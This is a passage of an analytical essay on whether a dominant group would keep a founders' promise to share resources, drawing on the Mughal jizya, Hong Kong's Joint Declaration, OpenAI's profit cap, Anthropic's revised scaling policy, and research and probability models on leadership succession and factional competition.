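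The timing does seem hard to explain by belief alone. But belief and politics are compatible explanations, since a ruler can win over the devout only with a measure they want. M. Athar Ali's counts of the Mughal nobility complicate both accounts. The share of Hindus among senior nobles rose to nearly a third in the last decades of the reign, after Aurangzeb had reimposed the tax. He kept rewarding the Hindus whose armies he needed and withdrew the exemption from the millions he could do without, whereas a controlling group could do without everyone it had promised to share with.

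Aurangzeb's successors gave the tax up again within a few years of his death in 1707, when the empire was much weaker.

### Hong Kong's fifty years

In the 1984 Joint Declaration, Britain and China agreed that China would resume sovereignty over the colony of Hong Kong in 1997. For fifty years after that, Hong Kong would keep its capitalist system, courts and civil liberties, and have a "high degree of autonomy". China's legislature, the National People's Congress, wrote these terms into the Basic Law, Hong Kong's constitution.

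The promise had more formal protection than either of the older ones. It was part of a treaty registered with the United Nations, Hong Kong had a respected court of final appeal, and Beijing could apply national laws there only in limited areas such as defence. But this protection had two large gaps. The treaty named no court or arbitrator to settle disputes, and the Basic Law gave the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress the final power to interpret that law, so the group that made the promise also decided what it meant.

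The Standing Committee used that power in 1999, when it overrode the Hong Kong court's interpretation of who had the right to live in the city. In 2003 the Hong Kong government tried to pass a security law, as the Basic Law required, but withdrew the bill after about half a million people marched against it. In 2014 Beijing ruled that voters could elect the chief executive directly only from candidates approved by a nominating committee. The Standing Committee's 2016 interpretation of how legislators must take their oaths led to the removal of six elected members. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said in 2017 that the Joint Declaration was a historical document with no practical significance.

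Mass protests against an extradition bill followed in 2019, some of them violent. On 30 June 2020 the Standing Committee passed a national security law for Hong Kong without putting it to the city's legislature. The law created offences of secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces, punishable by up to life imprisonment, and overrode conflicting local laws. The following year Beijing cut the legislature's directly elected seats from 35 of 70 to 20 of 90 and introduced vetting for all candidates.

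The British government says the security law was a clear and serious breach of the treaty, and since March 2021 it has considered China to be in ongoing non-compliance. It also opened a route to citizenship for Hong Kong residents with British national (overseas) status. The Chinese government denies any breach. It says that national security was always a matter for the central government, that the law targets a small number of offenders and restored order, and that Hong Kong keeps its separate economic and legal system. It also says that the treaty's promises were China's own statement of policy, and that Britain has had no right to supervise Hong Kong since 1997.

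By London's account, the promise failed after 23 of its 50 years, while Beijing maintains that it is still in force. The dispute is partly about which of the four tests to apply. Hong Kong still has its own currency, customs territory and commercial courts, so the promise might well count as kept under a test based on property. It would not under a test based on what people may do with their freedom, given the imprisonment of opposition politicians and the closure of newspapers.

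The dilution of Hong Kong's economic weight probably mattered too. Its economy was equal to about 18% of mainland China's in 1997 and less than 3% by 2020, because the mainland had grown much faster, not because Beijing had taken anything from the city. Damaging Hong Kong's reputation therefore hurt Beijing relatively less than it would have in 1997.

### OpenAI's non-profit and the profit cap

In all three histories, successors of the people who made the promise broke or narrowed it. But a group can also revise its founding promises under the same leaders, as two AI companies have done.

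OpenAI's founders launched it in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". No particular person could claim a share, but charity law gave the public some protection, because directors must use a charity's assets for its stated purpose and state attorneys general can enforce that duty.

In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm under the non-profit's control, saying it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff. Investors' returns were capped, at 100 times their investment for the first round, and everything above the cap would go to the non-profit. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit would have held shares but lost control. OpenAI said that investors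 providing so much capital wanted conventional shares. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would stay in control.

OpenAI completed the recapitalization in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove the new corporation's directors. It owns about 26% of the company and has a warrant for more shares if the company's value rises steeply. The recapitalization also removed the profit cap. Sam Altman, a co-founder and the chief executive, had written in May that the cap made sense when it seemed one AGI project might dominate, but not in a world with many strong competitors.

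Simple arithmetic shows what the public gained and lost. Suppose that the investors' capped returns would have come to \$1 trillion in total (an invented figure). Under the old terms, investors take the first trillion and the non-profit takes the rest. With a flat 26%, the non-profit gets more whenever the total value $V$, in trillions of dollars, satisfies

$$0.26\,V > V - 1$$

which holds up to about \$1.35 trillion. If the company is worth \$500 billion, the new terms give the non-profit \$130 billion instead of nothing. If it is worth \$10 trillion, they give it \$2.6 trillion instead of \$9 trillion, leaving the warrant aside. So the change may well be a good trade if OpenAI becomes an ordinary successful company. It is a bad one if OpenAI comes to dominate the world economy, which is the case for which the cap mattered most.

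The attorneys general also attached conditions to their approval, including that a safety committee under the non-profit can halt the release of a model. Their involvement is the most important difference between this case and the founders' settlement. OpenAI had announced a plan to end the non-profit's control, and it changed course partly because of officials it could not overrule.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

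Anthropic, an AI company started by former OpenAI employees, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). It pledged to pause the training of more capable models, or delay their release, whenever its safety measures fell short of what the models' abilities required. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's directors. The policy made one exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

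A year later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still contained a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but the exception to it was broader. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by GovAI, trace the change to a footnote under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was merely on track to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent measures.

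Version 3.0 came into effect in February 2026 without the pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) presents the main reason as a collective action problem, in which a careful developer that paused alone would lose its ability to do safety research and leave the least careful companies to set the pace. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark repeated in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic (2026) also said in its announcement that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the American government had turned towards competitiveness and away from safety rules, and that one company might be unable to provide some of the strongest protections.

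The timing resembles the older cases, because Anthropic kept the promise while the burden was manageable and withdrew it before it would have required a major sacrifice. Anthropic had met its previous set of requirements, which came into force in May 2025, at what it called reasonable cost. The next set looked far harder to meet. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to be ready by then except to pause development, potentially for years, or to restrict it almost as severely.

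It is less clear that the company did anything its founders would have rejected. It followed the amendment procedure that it had published in 2023, and it had warned from the start that the policy would change. Karnofsky also argues that the old rules were doing harm. A company that must stop when it crosses a threshold has a reason to conclude that it hasn't crossed it, and staff may waste effort on the letter of a rule that no longer reduces risk. But he accepts that many people had understood the pledge as binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the episode as a question of trust and notes that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments. (Karnofsky had, however, helped to develop the general idea of such policies in 2023.)

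Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more favourable. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think it is better to admit a constraint than to keep a promise that nobody will carry out. They also note that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place. Anthropic used to start from strict requirements that it could relax if rivals were lax. It now starts from looser ones and tightens them if rivals tighten theirs or if it has a clear lead. In place of the pledge, it publishes regular risk reports and a list of safety goals that it calls non-binding. Anthropic (2026) has since given the Trust the power to approve the outside experts who review those reports.

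The non-binding approach can still produce restraint. In November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed the early training of its next one by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This is some evidence that the February change did not reflect a loss of interest in safety, but it is weaker evidence about promises, because the company chose both the timing and the length of the delay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. Since February, Anthropic's restraint has depended mostly on its willingness.

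### What the five histories have in common

In four of the five cases, the people who narrowed the promise could cite a rule that allowed it. Louis XIV's commissioners cited an article of the Edict of Nantes, Beijing cited the Basic Law, OpenAI obtained the consent of the attorneys general, and Anthropic's board followed its own amendment procedure. Aurangzeb needed no such argument because Akbar had left no text to reinterpret. Following a procedure is therefore too weak a test of whether a revision is endorsed, unless the procedure requires consent from the recipients or from someone who can refuse on their behalf.

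Rulers also tended to withdraw or narrow their promises when keeping them meant giving up more than before, or when breaking them became less risky. This is a reason to worry that the founders' settlement would weaken as the group's territory grows. A tenth of all resources is a modest share when the group controls one solar system. If it controls a galaxy, a leader has far more to gain by taking that tenth back, even if the group could spare it just as easily.

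The two companies differ most from the rulers in the competition they face. Both said they made their revisions to keep up with rivals, and a group that ruled the world would have none. The companies' own terms even suggest that a dominant developer might behave better, since Anthropic still commits to delaying development for as long as it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. That commitment is untested, however, and the French case suggests that a ruler under less outside pressure may behave worse. Foreign powers were one influence on how the crown treated the Huguenots, and the harshest decrees came after Louis XIV made peace with the Dutch in 1678.

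The three older cases probably deserve more weight in judging the settlement, since each concerned a distinct population with its own way of life. The companies had made promises about their own conduct, to a public that owned nothing under those promises. But Anthropic's pledge lasted 29 months and OpenAI's profit cap less than seven years, so such promises may not be safe even while the founders are alive. The two dynasties took longer to reverse their grants. Louis XIII took the Huguenots' fortresses but let them keep their freedom of worship, and both Jahangir and Shah Jahan kept the jizya abolished. Henry's grandson and Akbar's great-grandson reversed what their ancestors had granted.

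## When one leader replaces another

The founders might keep the settlement because they doubt their own values or would be ashamed to break their word. Their successor would never have given his word and might not share their doubts. Similarly, Henry IV, who signed the Edict of Nantes, had been a Protestant, had led Huguenot armies, and knew how much harm the civil wars had done. His grandson Louis XIV, born forty years after the signing, inherited the edict as one policy among many.

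The people who pick the successor will probably look for qualities other than a willingness to keep the founders' promise. Joseph Torigian, who studies Soviet and Chinese elite politics, argues in Democracy Paradox's *Deng Xiaoping is Not Who You Think He is* (2023) that power struggles in China under Mao and in the 1980s were not contests between policy platforms. His book on the successions to Stalin and Mao is titled *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, after the factors he thinks mattered more. If he is right, a contender's opinion of those who benefit from the promise would hardly affect his chances.

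A ruler's own appointments can also limit who succeeds him. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a formal model in which repression reduces the immediate threat to a dictator but makes losing power later more dangerous for him. He therefore promotes people more for loyalty and less for competence, and the next leader is likely to be someone he promoted. A successor chosen for loyalty to the ruler may not care about the ruler's promises.

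The people who helped a new leader win also expect rewards. The founders' supporters already hold the best posts in the group's own 70% and will resist losing them. The recipients' 30% is the largest pool of resources that a successor could hand out without taking from insiders.

### The crown-prince problem

A founder who worries about this could name an heir who believes in the settlement. But an heir gains more than anyone from the ruler's death, and his position lets him gather a following while he waits. The political scientist John Herz described this in 1952 as the crown-prince problem. Naming nobody is also dangerous. Without an agreed successor, the ruler's supporters can't count on keeping their posts after he dies, so they prepare for a struggle, and some may decide to strike first. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) call this the coordination problem in *Delivering Stability*.

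Most modern autocrats avoid naming a successor, according to Good Authority, because they fear that a rival could use the position to build support and unseat them. This fear seems reasonable. In 2019, after 29 years as president of Kazakhstan, Nursultan Nazarbayev handed the office to Kassym-Jomart Tokayev but kept real power as chairman of the security council. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) recounts how Tokayev used mass protests in January 2022 to force Nazarbayev out of that post and arrest his allies. Other insiders may object even to a loyal heir. Zimbabwe's army removed Robert Mugabe when he seemed to be preparing for his wife to succeed him.

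The Mughal war of succession that brought Aurangzeb to power followed a similar pattern. Shah Jahan had favoured his eldest son, Dara Shikoh, who translated Hindu scriptures into Persian and argued that Hinduism and Islam shared the same truths. Dara's three brothers had their own armies and knew that losing could mean death. Aurangzeb won, imprisoned his father and had Dara killed in 1659. Nobody can know how Dara would have ruled, but his views were the closest of the four brothers' to Akbar's, and they did little to help him in battle.

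The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1987 that primogeniture, inheritance by the eldest son, solves both problems. Everybody knows who comes next, so the elite don't need to fight over the succession. The heir is also a generation younger than the ruler, so he can wait his turn. Kokkonen and Sundell tested this on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They compared primogeniture with election by the elite and with agnatic seniority, in which the throne passes to the ruler's brothers before his sons. They counted a monarch as deposed if domestic enemies murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war.

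| Succession rule | Monarchs | Deposed | Average reign | Average age gap to successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primogeniture | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 22.3 years |
| Election | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 15.3 years |
| Agnatic seniority | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 9.6 years |

After accounting for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state, the two researchers found that monarchs under primogeniture had a 63% lower hazard of being deposed than elected ones. Perhaps only strong dynasties could impose primogeniture, so the researchers also compared the twelve states that changed their succession rule with themselves before and after the change. The hazard was still about two-thirds lower under primogeniture. This is fairly good evidence that primogeniture made monarchs more secure, although kings may have changed the rule when they were already secure.

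Kokkonen and Sundell also found that monarchs whose brothers succeeded them were four to six times as likely to have been deposed as monarchs whose sons did. But the deposition may explain who came next, rather than the reverse, because rebels who overthrow a king seldom crown his son. Kokkonen and Sundell acknowledge a problem of this kind. Later work suggests that ambitious relatives are less of a threat than the crown-prince problem implies. Kokkonen, Krishnarajan and colleagues (2021) studied 27 European monarchies and found that relatives on balance protected a ruler. Male relatives did so mainly by deterring challengers from outside the family.

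Fixed rules also seem to help rulers who are not kings. Erica Frantz and Elizabeth Stein compared dictatorships since the Second World War and found that leaders faced fewer coup attempts where formal rules governed the succession. Anne Meng's research on African autocracies links constitutional rules for replacing a leader with more peaceful handovers. Such rules matter to the recipients because a ruler who has just won a war for the throne owes more favours to more people. OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022) describes how disputed successions in Europe often led to war. Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* reports that the same sample of 27 monarchies had fewer civil wars during successions under primogeniture.

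But a succession rule that makes the ruler safe can still bring someone to power who dislikes the promise. Louis XIV became king at four under a rule that nobody disputed, and he later revoked the Edict of Nantes. Tanzania's constitution names the vice-president as successor if the president dies, and Samia Suluhu Hassan took the oath two days after John Magufuli died in March 2021. She belonged to his party and had been his running mate, but within months she had reversed his refusal to treat Covid-19 as a serious threat. Most people would call that an improvement, but it also shows how fast a policy can change after an orderly handover.

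### Regimes that outlive their leaders

A leader's death rarely brings down an autocratic regime. *When Dictators Die* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2016) examines all 79 autocratic leaders who died in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime was still in place a year later in 87% of those cases, compared with 43% when leaders left office in other ways, according to ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns*. Part of the gap probably exists because leaders who died in office tended to lead regimes that were already secure. They had ruled for an average of 16 years, compared with seven for the others. Coups and civil wars, by contrast, often target the regime itself.

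Kendall-Taylor and Frantz explain in a 2022 article that a regime's insiders hold together when a leader dies because they have a strong incentive to agree on a candidate who can guarantee their continued access to the benefits of power. In the controlling group, that guarantee would cover the insiders' posts and incomes. It would not require the candidate to protect the recipients, and a candidate might win support by offering the insiders some of what the recipients hold.

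Comparing periods under different leaders isn't enough to show whether a change of leader alters what a government does, because events often cause leaders to change. Coups are less likely when the economy is growing, for instance, and American presidents are less likely to win re-election during a recession. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office from illness or accident, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. Their data covered 1,108 leaders of 130 countries from 1945 to 2000. Kellogg Insight's *Do Leaders Matter?* reports 65 deaths from natural causes and 12 in accidents.

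Growth rates shifted after these deaths by more than chance would explain, and monetary policy changed too. The effect on growth was strongest in autocracies where leaders faced few constraints. *Leader Value Added*, a later study of individual leaders, puts the implied standard deviation of a leader's contribution to growth at about 1.5 percentage points. It also notes that Jones and Olken's method reveals little about whether any particular leader was good or bad. The sample is small, and only 22 of the leaders who died led democracies, so the weak result for democracies may mean only that the study failed to detect an effect.

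Economic growth is only loosely comparable to a promise. But a leader has limited control over growth and could cancel the recipients' shares with an order. So if replacing one autocrat with another visibly changes growth, it should change deliberate policies at least as much. The controlling group's leader would also face fewer constraints than any autocrat in the data.

In the Soviet Union, policy moved back and forth while one party stayed in power. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz describe how repression eased under Khrushchev after Stalin's death, tightened again under Brezhnev, and eased once more under Gorbachev. They also find that repression tended to ease in the five years after a leader went in the autocracies they studied from 1992 to 2019, especially if the leader had ruled for twenty years or more. But long-serving leaders usually become more repressive towards the end, so the easing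 may be only a return to normal and may offer the recipients little encouragement.

### What happened after Stalin and Mao

The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession is central to why totalitarian regimes did not last. In extracts from his chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", published by Econlib (2005), he notes that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that after Mao died, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives and began to introduce markets. Caplan concludes that to last, a totalitarian regime must solve succession. But its future leaders need to know enough about freer countries to keep up with them, and he blames that same knowledge for the Soviet party's loss of faith.

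Caplan (2010) says the Soviet Union fell because Gorbachev's generation "just weren't evil enough to retain power". In Bet On It's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, he explains how such people reached the top. Revolutions select for violent, risk-taking true believers. Once the regime is stable, a career in it attracts cautious opportunists, who greatly outnumber the believers after two generations. Hereditary dictators have gone through even less selection for ruthlessness, so Caplan thinks they are the most likely to give up power peacefully.

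Gorbachev also faced problems that Caplan's account plays down. The New York Review of Books describes him as a fourth- or fifth-generation leader, born after the revolution of 1917, who came to power when the country had lost its economic competition with the West. A more ruthless man might have held on to power, but he would have faced the same failing economy. The Soviet Communist Party ruled for 38 years after Stalin's death, and the Chinese Communist Party still rules China. Caplan's examples are therefore better evidence that successors change a founder's policies than that they bring down his regime.

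The kind of selection Caplan describes could easily harm the settlement. The founders would believe in pluralism, but once the group was powerful and secure, it would attract people who want a career. Cautious opportunists tend to leave a policy alone if changing it is risky, but the recipients can't make it risky to change the settlement.

Leaders who follow an extreme leader are also likely to be less extreme, for purely statistical reasons. Stalin and Mao were extreme, so almost anyone who followed them was likely to be milder. Rulers who could keep everything but give away 30% would be extreme in the other direction, so their successors would probably be less generous. Suppose willingness to share is normally distributed among potential leaders, the founders are two standard deviations above the mean, and each leader's willingness has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous leader's. If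 anyone below the mean would break the promise, the first successor has a 12% chance of being below the mean, the second 30% and the third 40%.

The exact numbers depend on invented inputs, but they suggest that the promise could survive the first handover more easily than later ones. This is in tension with the finding that constitutions become safer with age, but it fits the Edict of Nantes and Akbar's abolition of the jizya, both of which outlasted the reign of the founder's son.

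### Counting handovers

A simpler calculation gives every successor the same chance of keeping the settlement. Let that chance be 0.9, and let each leader rule for 20 years. A century then contains five handovers and five centuries contain 25, so the chances that nobody has broken the promise are

$$0.9^{5} \approx 0.59 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.9^{25} \approx 0.07$$

So 59% of settlements last a century and 7% last five centuries. For a settlement to have a 50% chance of lasting five centuries, there would have to be about a 97.3% chance that each successor keeps it.

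It is hard to know whether a 0.9 probability that each successor keeps the settlement is realistic. After the original grants, the French and Mughal crowns passed to five new rulers in total, up to and including the two who broke the promises. That 40% failure rate is surely too high in general, because both histories were chosen for their failures. A 10% risk every 20 years is equivalent to a hazard of about 0.5% a year, towards the safer end of the range between empires (0.3%) and constitutions (3.6%). At 1% a year, each successor would keep the settlement with probability 0.82, and fewer than one settlement in a hundred would last five centuries.

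The number of handovers matters as much as the risk at each one. If the group's leaders served as long as the average monarch under primogeniture, a century would contain 4.6 handovers and the settlement would have a 61% chance of lasting through it. If they served only as long as the average elected monarch, there would be about eight handovers and a 43% chance. A rule that protects leaders from their rivals therefore helps the recipients a little, even if it doesn't select leaders who like them.

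Some groups will also be better than others at choosing leaders, which matters for the same reason as the earlier mix of sturdy and fragile settlements. If half of all groups choose successors who keep the settlement 99% of the time and the other half choose successors who keep it 81% of the time, the average is still 90%, but the chance that a settlement lasts five centuries rises from 7% to 39%.

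So far a single bad ruler ends the settlement for good. A later ruler might restore it, though, as the Mughal emperors who followed Aurangzeb did when they gave up the jizya. Suppose there is a 10% chance of breach at each handover while the settlement is in force, and a 5% chance of restoration at each handover while it is not. In the long run, the fraction of the time $p$ that the settlement is in force must satisfy

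$$p = 0.9\,p + 0.05\,(1-p)$$

which gives $p = 1/3$. Starting from a settlement in force, the probability that it is in force after $n$ handovers is

$$p_n = \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3}\,(0.85)^n$$

That comes to 63% after one century and 34% after five centuries. Restoration makes little difference in the first century but a very large difference after that.

Having the settlement in force one third of the time is worse to live through than it sounds, because the broken periods are so long. With these numbers, the settlement lasts an average of 200 years and then stays broken for an average of 400. A community that gets back its 10% after four centuries doesn't get back what it would have built in the meantime, and many of its members may have left or given up their way of life. French Protestants regained their civil rights 102 years after Louis XIV revoked the edict, and by then most of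 the families who had fled were settled abroad.

Shares can also be restored only if their recipients still exist. If every breach destroys the recipients, the 5% chance of restoration becomes zero, and the chance that the settlement is in force after five centuries falls back to 7% and keeps falling toward zero. If one breach in five destroys them, the settlement has about a 28% chance of being in force after five centuries, and that chance then halves roughly every 2,000 years.

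The founders should therefore work on recovery as well as prevention. In the long run, doubling the chance of restoration from 5% to 10% has the same effect as halving the chance of breach, since either change would leave the settlement in force half the time. They could, for instance, let each community keep people and archives in many distant places, so that one hostile ruler would struggle to eliminate it. This would help less against a ruler determined to reach every one of those places.

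### Rulers who do not die

Even if people stopped ageing, leaders would still be replaced, because most dictators lose power for some other reason first. Finnveden and his co-authors at Forethought report an estimate by the researcher Anders Sandberg that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. According to data from the political scientist Milan Svolik, which Kokkonen and Sundell cite, most exits from office in authoritarian regimes between 1946 and 2008 broke the constitutional rules, and people inside the ruling elite arranged more than two-thirds of those unconstitutional exits.

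Sandberg's estimate of four years depends on how easily other people can remove a dictator, and a controlling group might make that much harder. A leader with a 10% chance each year of being overthrown and a 2% chance of dying would expect to rule for about eight years, and abolishing death would raise that to ten. If loyal AI forces cut the risk of overthrow to 0.1% a year, he would expect to rule for about 48 years, and abolishing death would raise that to 1,000. Sandberg's estimate is therefore probably a poor guide to a world in which AI has made coups rare.

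Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, by MacAskill, argues that death has always limited how long any one set of values lasts, because new generations replace the people who hold them. That limit would not apply to a ruler who could live indefinitely, as a digital mind or through medicine. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Without outside interference, that regime could last as long as the copies did.

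If people stop dying, the effect on the recipients depends on who is in power at the time. An immortal founder who believes in pluralism spares them the risk that a successor will break the promise. But if the immortal ruler despises them, they lose the main way a broken promise could be restored, which is for a successor to restore it. In the calculation above, ending death lowers both the rate of breach and the rate of restoration, so the settlement stays much longer in whatever condition it was in when death ended.

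Long-lived rulers can also change their minds. Deng Xiaoping belonged to the revolutionary generation and had served Mao for decades before he dismantled much of Mao's economic system. Caplan suggests in Bet On It that Deng may have lost his faith after Red Guards crippled his son. Aurangzeb ruled for two decades before he reimposed the jizya. Ordinary people also seem to underestimate how much they will change. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson surveyed more than 19,000 adults. Across ages 18 to 68, people expected less change over the next decade, including in their values, than people about ten years older reported over the past decade. The reports of past change rely on fallible memory, but the gap is a reason for founders to doubt their own forecasts.

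If an immortal ruler has a 10% chance of turning against the settlement in any 20 years, the settlement has a 59% chance of surviving a century and a 7% chance of surviving five, just as it would under a line of mortal successors with the same risk. Immortality improves the odds only if one person's values change less in 20 years than values typically differ between a leader and his successor. That is probably true over decades, but nobody has evidence about how a person's values change over centuries.

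MacAskill also considers people who fix their own beliefs, such as a zealot who makes himself permanently certain of his religion. A founder could fix his commitment to the recipients in the same way. He then couldn't make changes he would now endorse, such as forbidding a kind of digital mind that turned out to be suffering.

### Choosing and binding the next leader

The founders could start with a fixed order of succession, since there is good evidence that such rules prevent struggles. A company or party is unlikely to choose primogeniture, but the founders could copy what made it work by having the leader's successor named well in advance and choosing someone much younger than the leader. This would leave the successor's attitude to the recipients to chance, so the founders would need other safeguards for that.

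Overlapping terms would help because no single new person would hold supreme authority. Suppose a council of nine rules the group, a majority can break the settlement, and each member independently has a 10% chance of wanting to. The chance that at least five want to is about 0.09%, compared with 10% for a single leader. This improvement depends almost entirely on the members' independence. Suppose instead that one generation in twenty is hostile to the recipients, and that each member in such a generation has a 70% chance of wanting to break the settlement. Even if the overall average is still 10%, the chance of a hostile majority rises to about 4.5%, because the members tend to turn hostile together.

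Staggered terms reduce this risk. If each member serves 18 years and one of the nine seats falls vacant every two years, a newly hostile generation needs eight years, from the first appointment to the fifth, to fill a majority of the seats. That may be long enough for brief hostility to fade. Staggered terms won't stop a change of attitude that lasts for decades, and a leader who can add seats to the council doesn't have to wait for vacancies.

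Another option is to require several separate bodies to approve each new leader, any of which could reject a candidate who seems hostile to the settlement. Even a fairly modest ability to judge character would help a great deal. If one body detects half of the hostile candidates, the risk at each handover falls from 10% to about 5.3%, and the settlement's chance of lasting five centuries rises from 7% to 26%. If a second body independently detects half of those who remain, the chance rises to about 50%.

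But candidates will know what the bodies are looking for. An ambitious candidate can praise the settlement for twenty years without meaning it, and a good actor may well fool both bodies. Nazarbayev presumably thought he knew Tokayev well when he chose him as his successor. Elections also made European monarchs less secure than primogeniture did, so a demanding selection process could bring back the struggles that a fixed order of succession prevents. One compromise would be for several bodies to approve a short list of young candidates before any vacancy arises, then fill each vacancy from the list in a fixed order.

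Oaths are easy to require, but they do little on their own. Louis XIV confirmed the Edict of Nantes in 1652, when he was thirteen and the Huguenots had stayed loyal to him during a civil war, and he revoked it 33 years later. Venice had a stronger oath. Each new doge, the head of state, swore to a written list of limits on his power, which a committee revised before every election. After he died, inquisitors examined his conduct and could fine his heirs. The Venetians also executed one doge for plotting against the republic in 1355 and forced another to resign in 1457. The oath constrained the doge because a powerful nobility could punish him. In the controlling group, only other members could punish a leader who broke an oath, and they would have to care about the recipients enough to try.

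Training an heir might change what he wants. The founders could have future leaders live among the recipients for some years, so that they knew the people whose shares they would later control. The group could also teach its heirs the founders' reasons for sharing. With no rival state to learn from, the heirs would be free of the competing influences that worried Caplan's totalitarians. It is hard to say how well this would work, since Shah Jahan's sons Dara and Aurangzeb grew up at the same court and turned out very differently.

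More drastic methods of shaping heirs may become available. Caplan, quoted by Econlib, warns that a regime could use genetic testing to exclude people with unwelcome predispositions. MacAskill expects that people will eventually be able to choose the preferences of biological children as well as those of AI systems. A group could use either technique to produce heirs who would never want to break its promise. The main danger is that whoever controls the process at the time could just as easily use it to prevent heirs from ever wanting to restore a broken promise. The founders would probably be wiser to divide control of the training among several bodies and leave heirs free to disagree about everything except the recipients' consent. They could also keep the original terms where a later ruler can't secretly change them, perhaps with copied or stored minds that could be asked what the founders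 meant.

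## When factions compete inside the group

A new leader might end the settlement because he never wanted it. Competition between factions could end it even if everyone in the group would rather keep it, because a faction seeking support gives up less by offering the recipients' shares than by offering anything else.

Suppose two factions that both approve of the settlement compete to lead the group, and both need the support of the same undecided officials. Insiders who lost part of the group's own 70% might join the rival, but the recipients have no say in who wins. Each faction values winning at 100 and the settlement's survival at 10. If both make the same choice about whether to offer the officials the recipients' shares, each has an even chance of winning. If only one offers them, it wins nine times out of ten and then has to deliver what it promised. The table shows what a faction can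 expect.

| | Rival leaves the shares alone | Rival offers the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Faction leaves the shares alone | 60 | 11 |
| Faction offers the shares | 91 | 50 |

Each faction does better by offering the shares, whatever its rival does. So both offer them, the settlement ends, and each faction expects 50 instead of the 60 it could have had.

Caring more about the settlement helps only if the factions also trust each other. With these odds, a faction that valued the settlement at more than about 44 would not offer the shares if it expected its rival not to. If it expected its rival to offer them, it would refrain only if it valued the settlement at more than 400, four times as much as winning. Rivals who compete repeatedly can keep a truce by punishing whoever breaks it, but the loser of a struggle for supreme power may be imprisoned before it can retaliate.

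### Whose support a leader needs

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors set out selectorate theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the members of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. The leader can reward the coalition with private benefits, such as money and posts, or with public goods that benefit everyone, such as safe streets. A leader with 30 units of money can pay ten supporters 3 units each, but ten thousand supporters would get only 0.003 each. Leaders with small coalitions therefore rely on private benefits, and people outside the coalition get little. Leaders with large coalitions get more support for their money from public goods, which outsiders also enjoy.

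A larger coalition would help the recipients less than the theory might suggest, because a reserved share of resources is not a public good. Half the members of the controlling group could divide up the 30% just as ten generals could. But each would gain much less, so even a mild sense of obligation might stop them.

The theory also explains why supporters stay loyal to bad leaders. According to Egorov and Sonin's *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (2026), members of the winning coalition cannot be sure that a challenger would include them in his. Suppose a leader needs ten supporters from a selectorate of 1,000, and a challenger would eventually pick his own ten at random. A supporter who defects has a 1% chance of a lasting place, so in a simplified version of the theory the leader can keep his loyalty by giving him little more than 1% of what the place could pay. If the leader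 needed 500 supporters out of 1,000, he would have to pay out about half of everything.

So a secure leader with a small coalition can easily keep the settlement if he wants to. The danger to the recipients grows when a challenger appears, because the challenger has to offer the leader's supporters more than they already get, and the recipients' shares are an obvious source.

Leaders can seize outsiders' property more easily when they can do it in secret. Egorov and Sonin describe a model by Scott Gehlbach and Philip Keefer in which members of a ruling party learn when the leadership seizes another member's property, and so have a reason to protect each other. In the model, nobody else finds out when the leadership takes an outsider's property. The founders could require the group to report every change in the recipients' holdings to all factions, but this would protect the recipients only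 if the factions took a seizure as a sign that they could be next.

Patrick Francois, Ilia Rainer and Francesco Trebbi found that African ruling coalitions are relatively large and represent ethnic groups in proportion to their size. This is some evidence that rulers share more widely than they have to, but they may share because an excluded ethnic group can often support a coup or a rebellion. Jennifer Gandhi and Adam Przeworski's data on dictatorships from 1946 to 1996 fit this explanation, since dictators who faced a threat of rebellion made larger concessions. The recipients of the founders' promise pose no such threat, so the ruling group would lack this reason to share with them.

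### How leaders fall, and how some escape their allies

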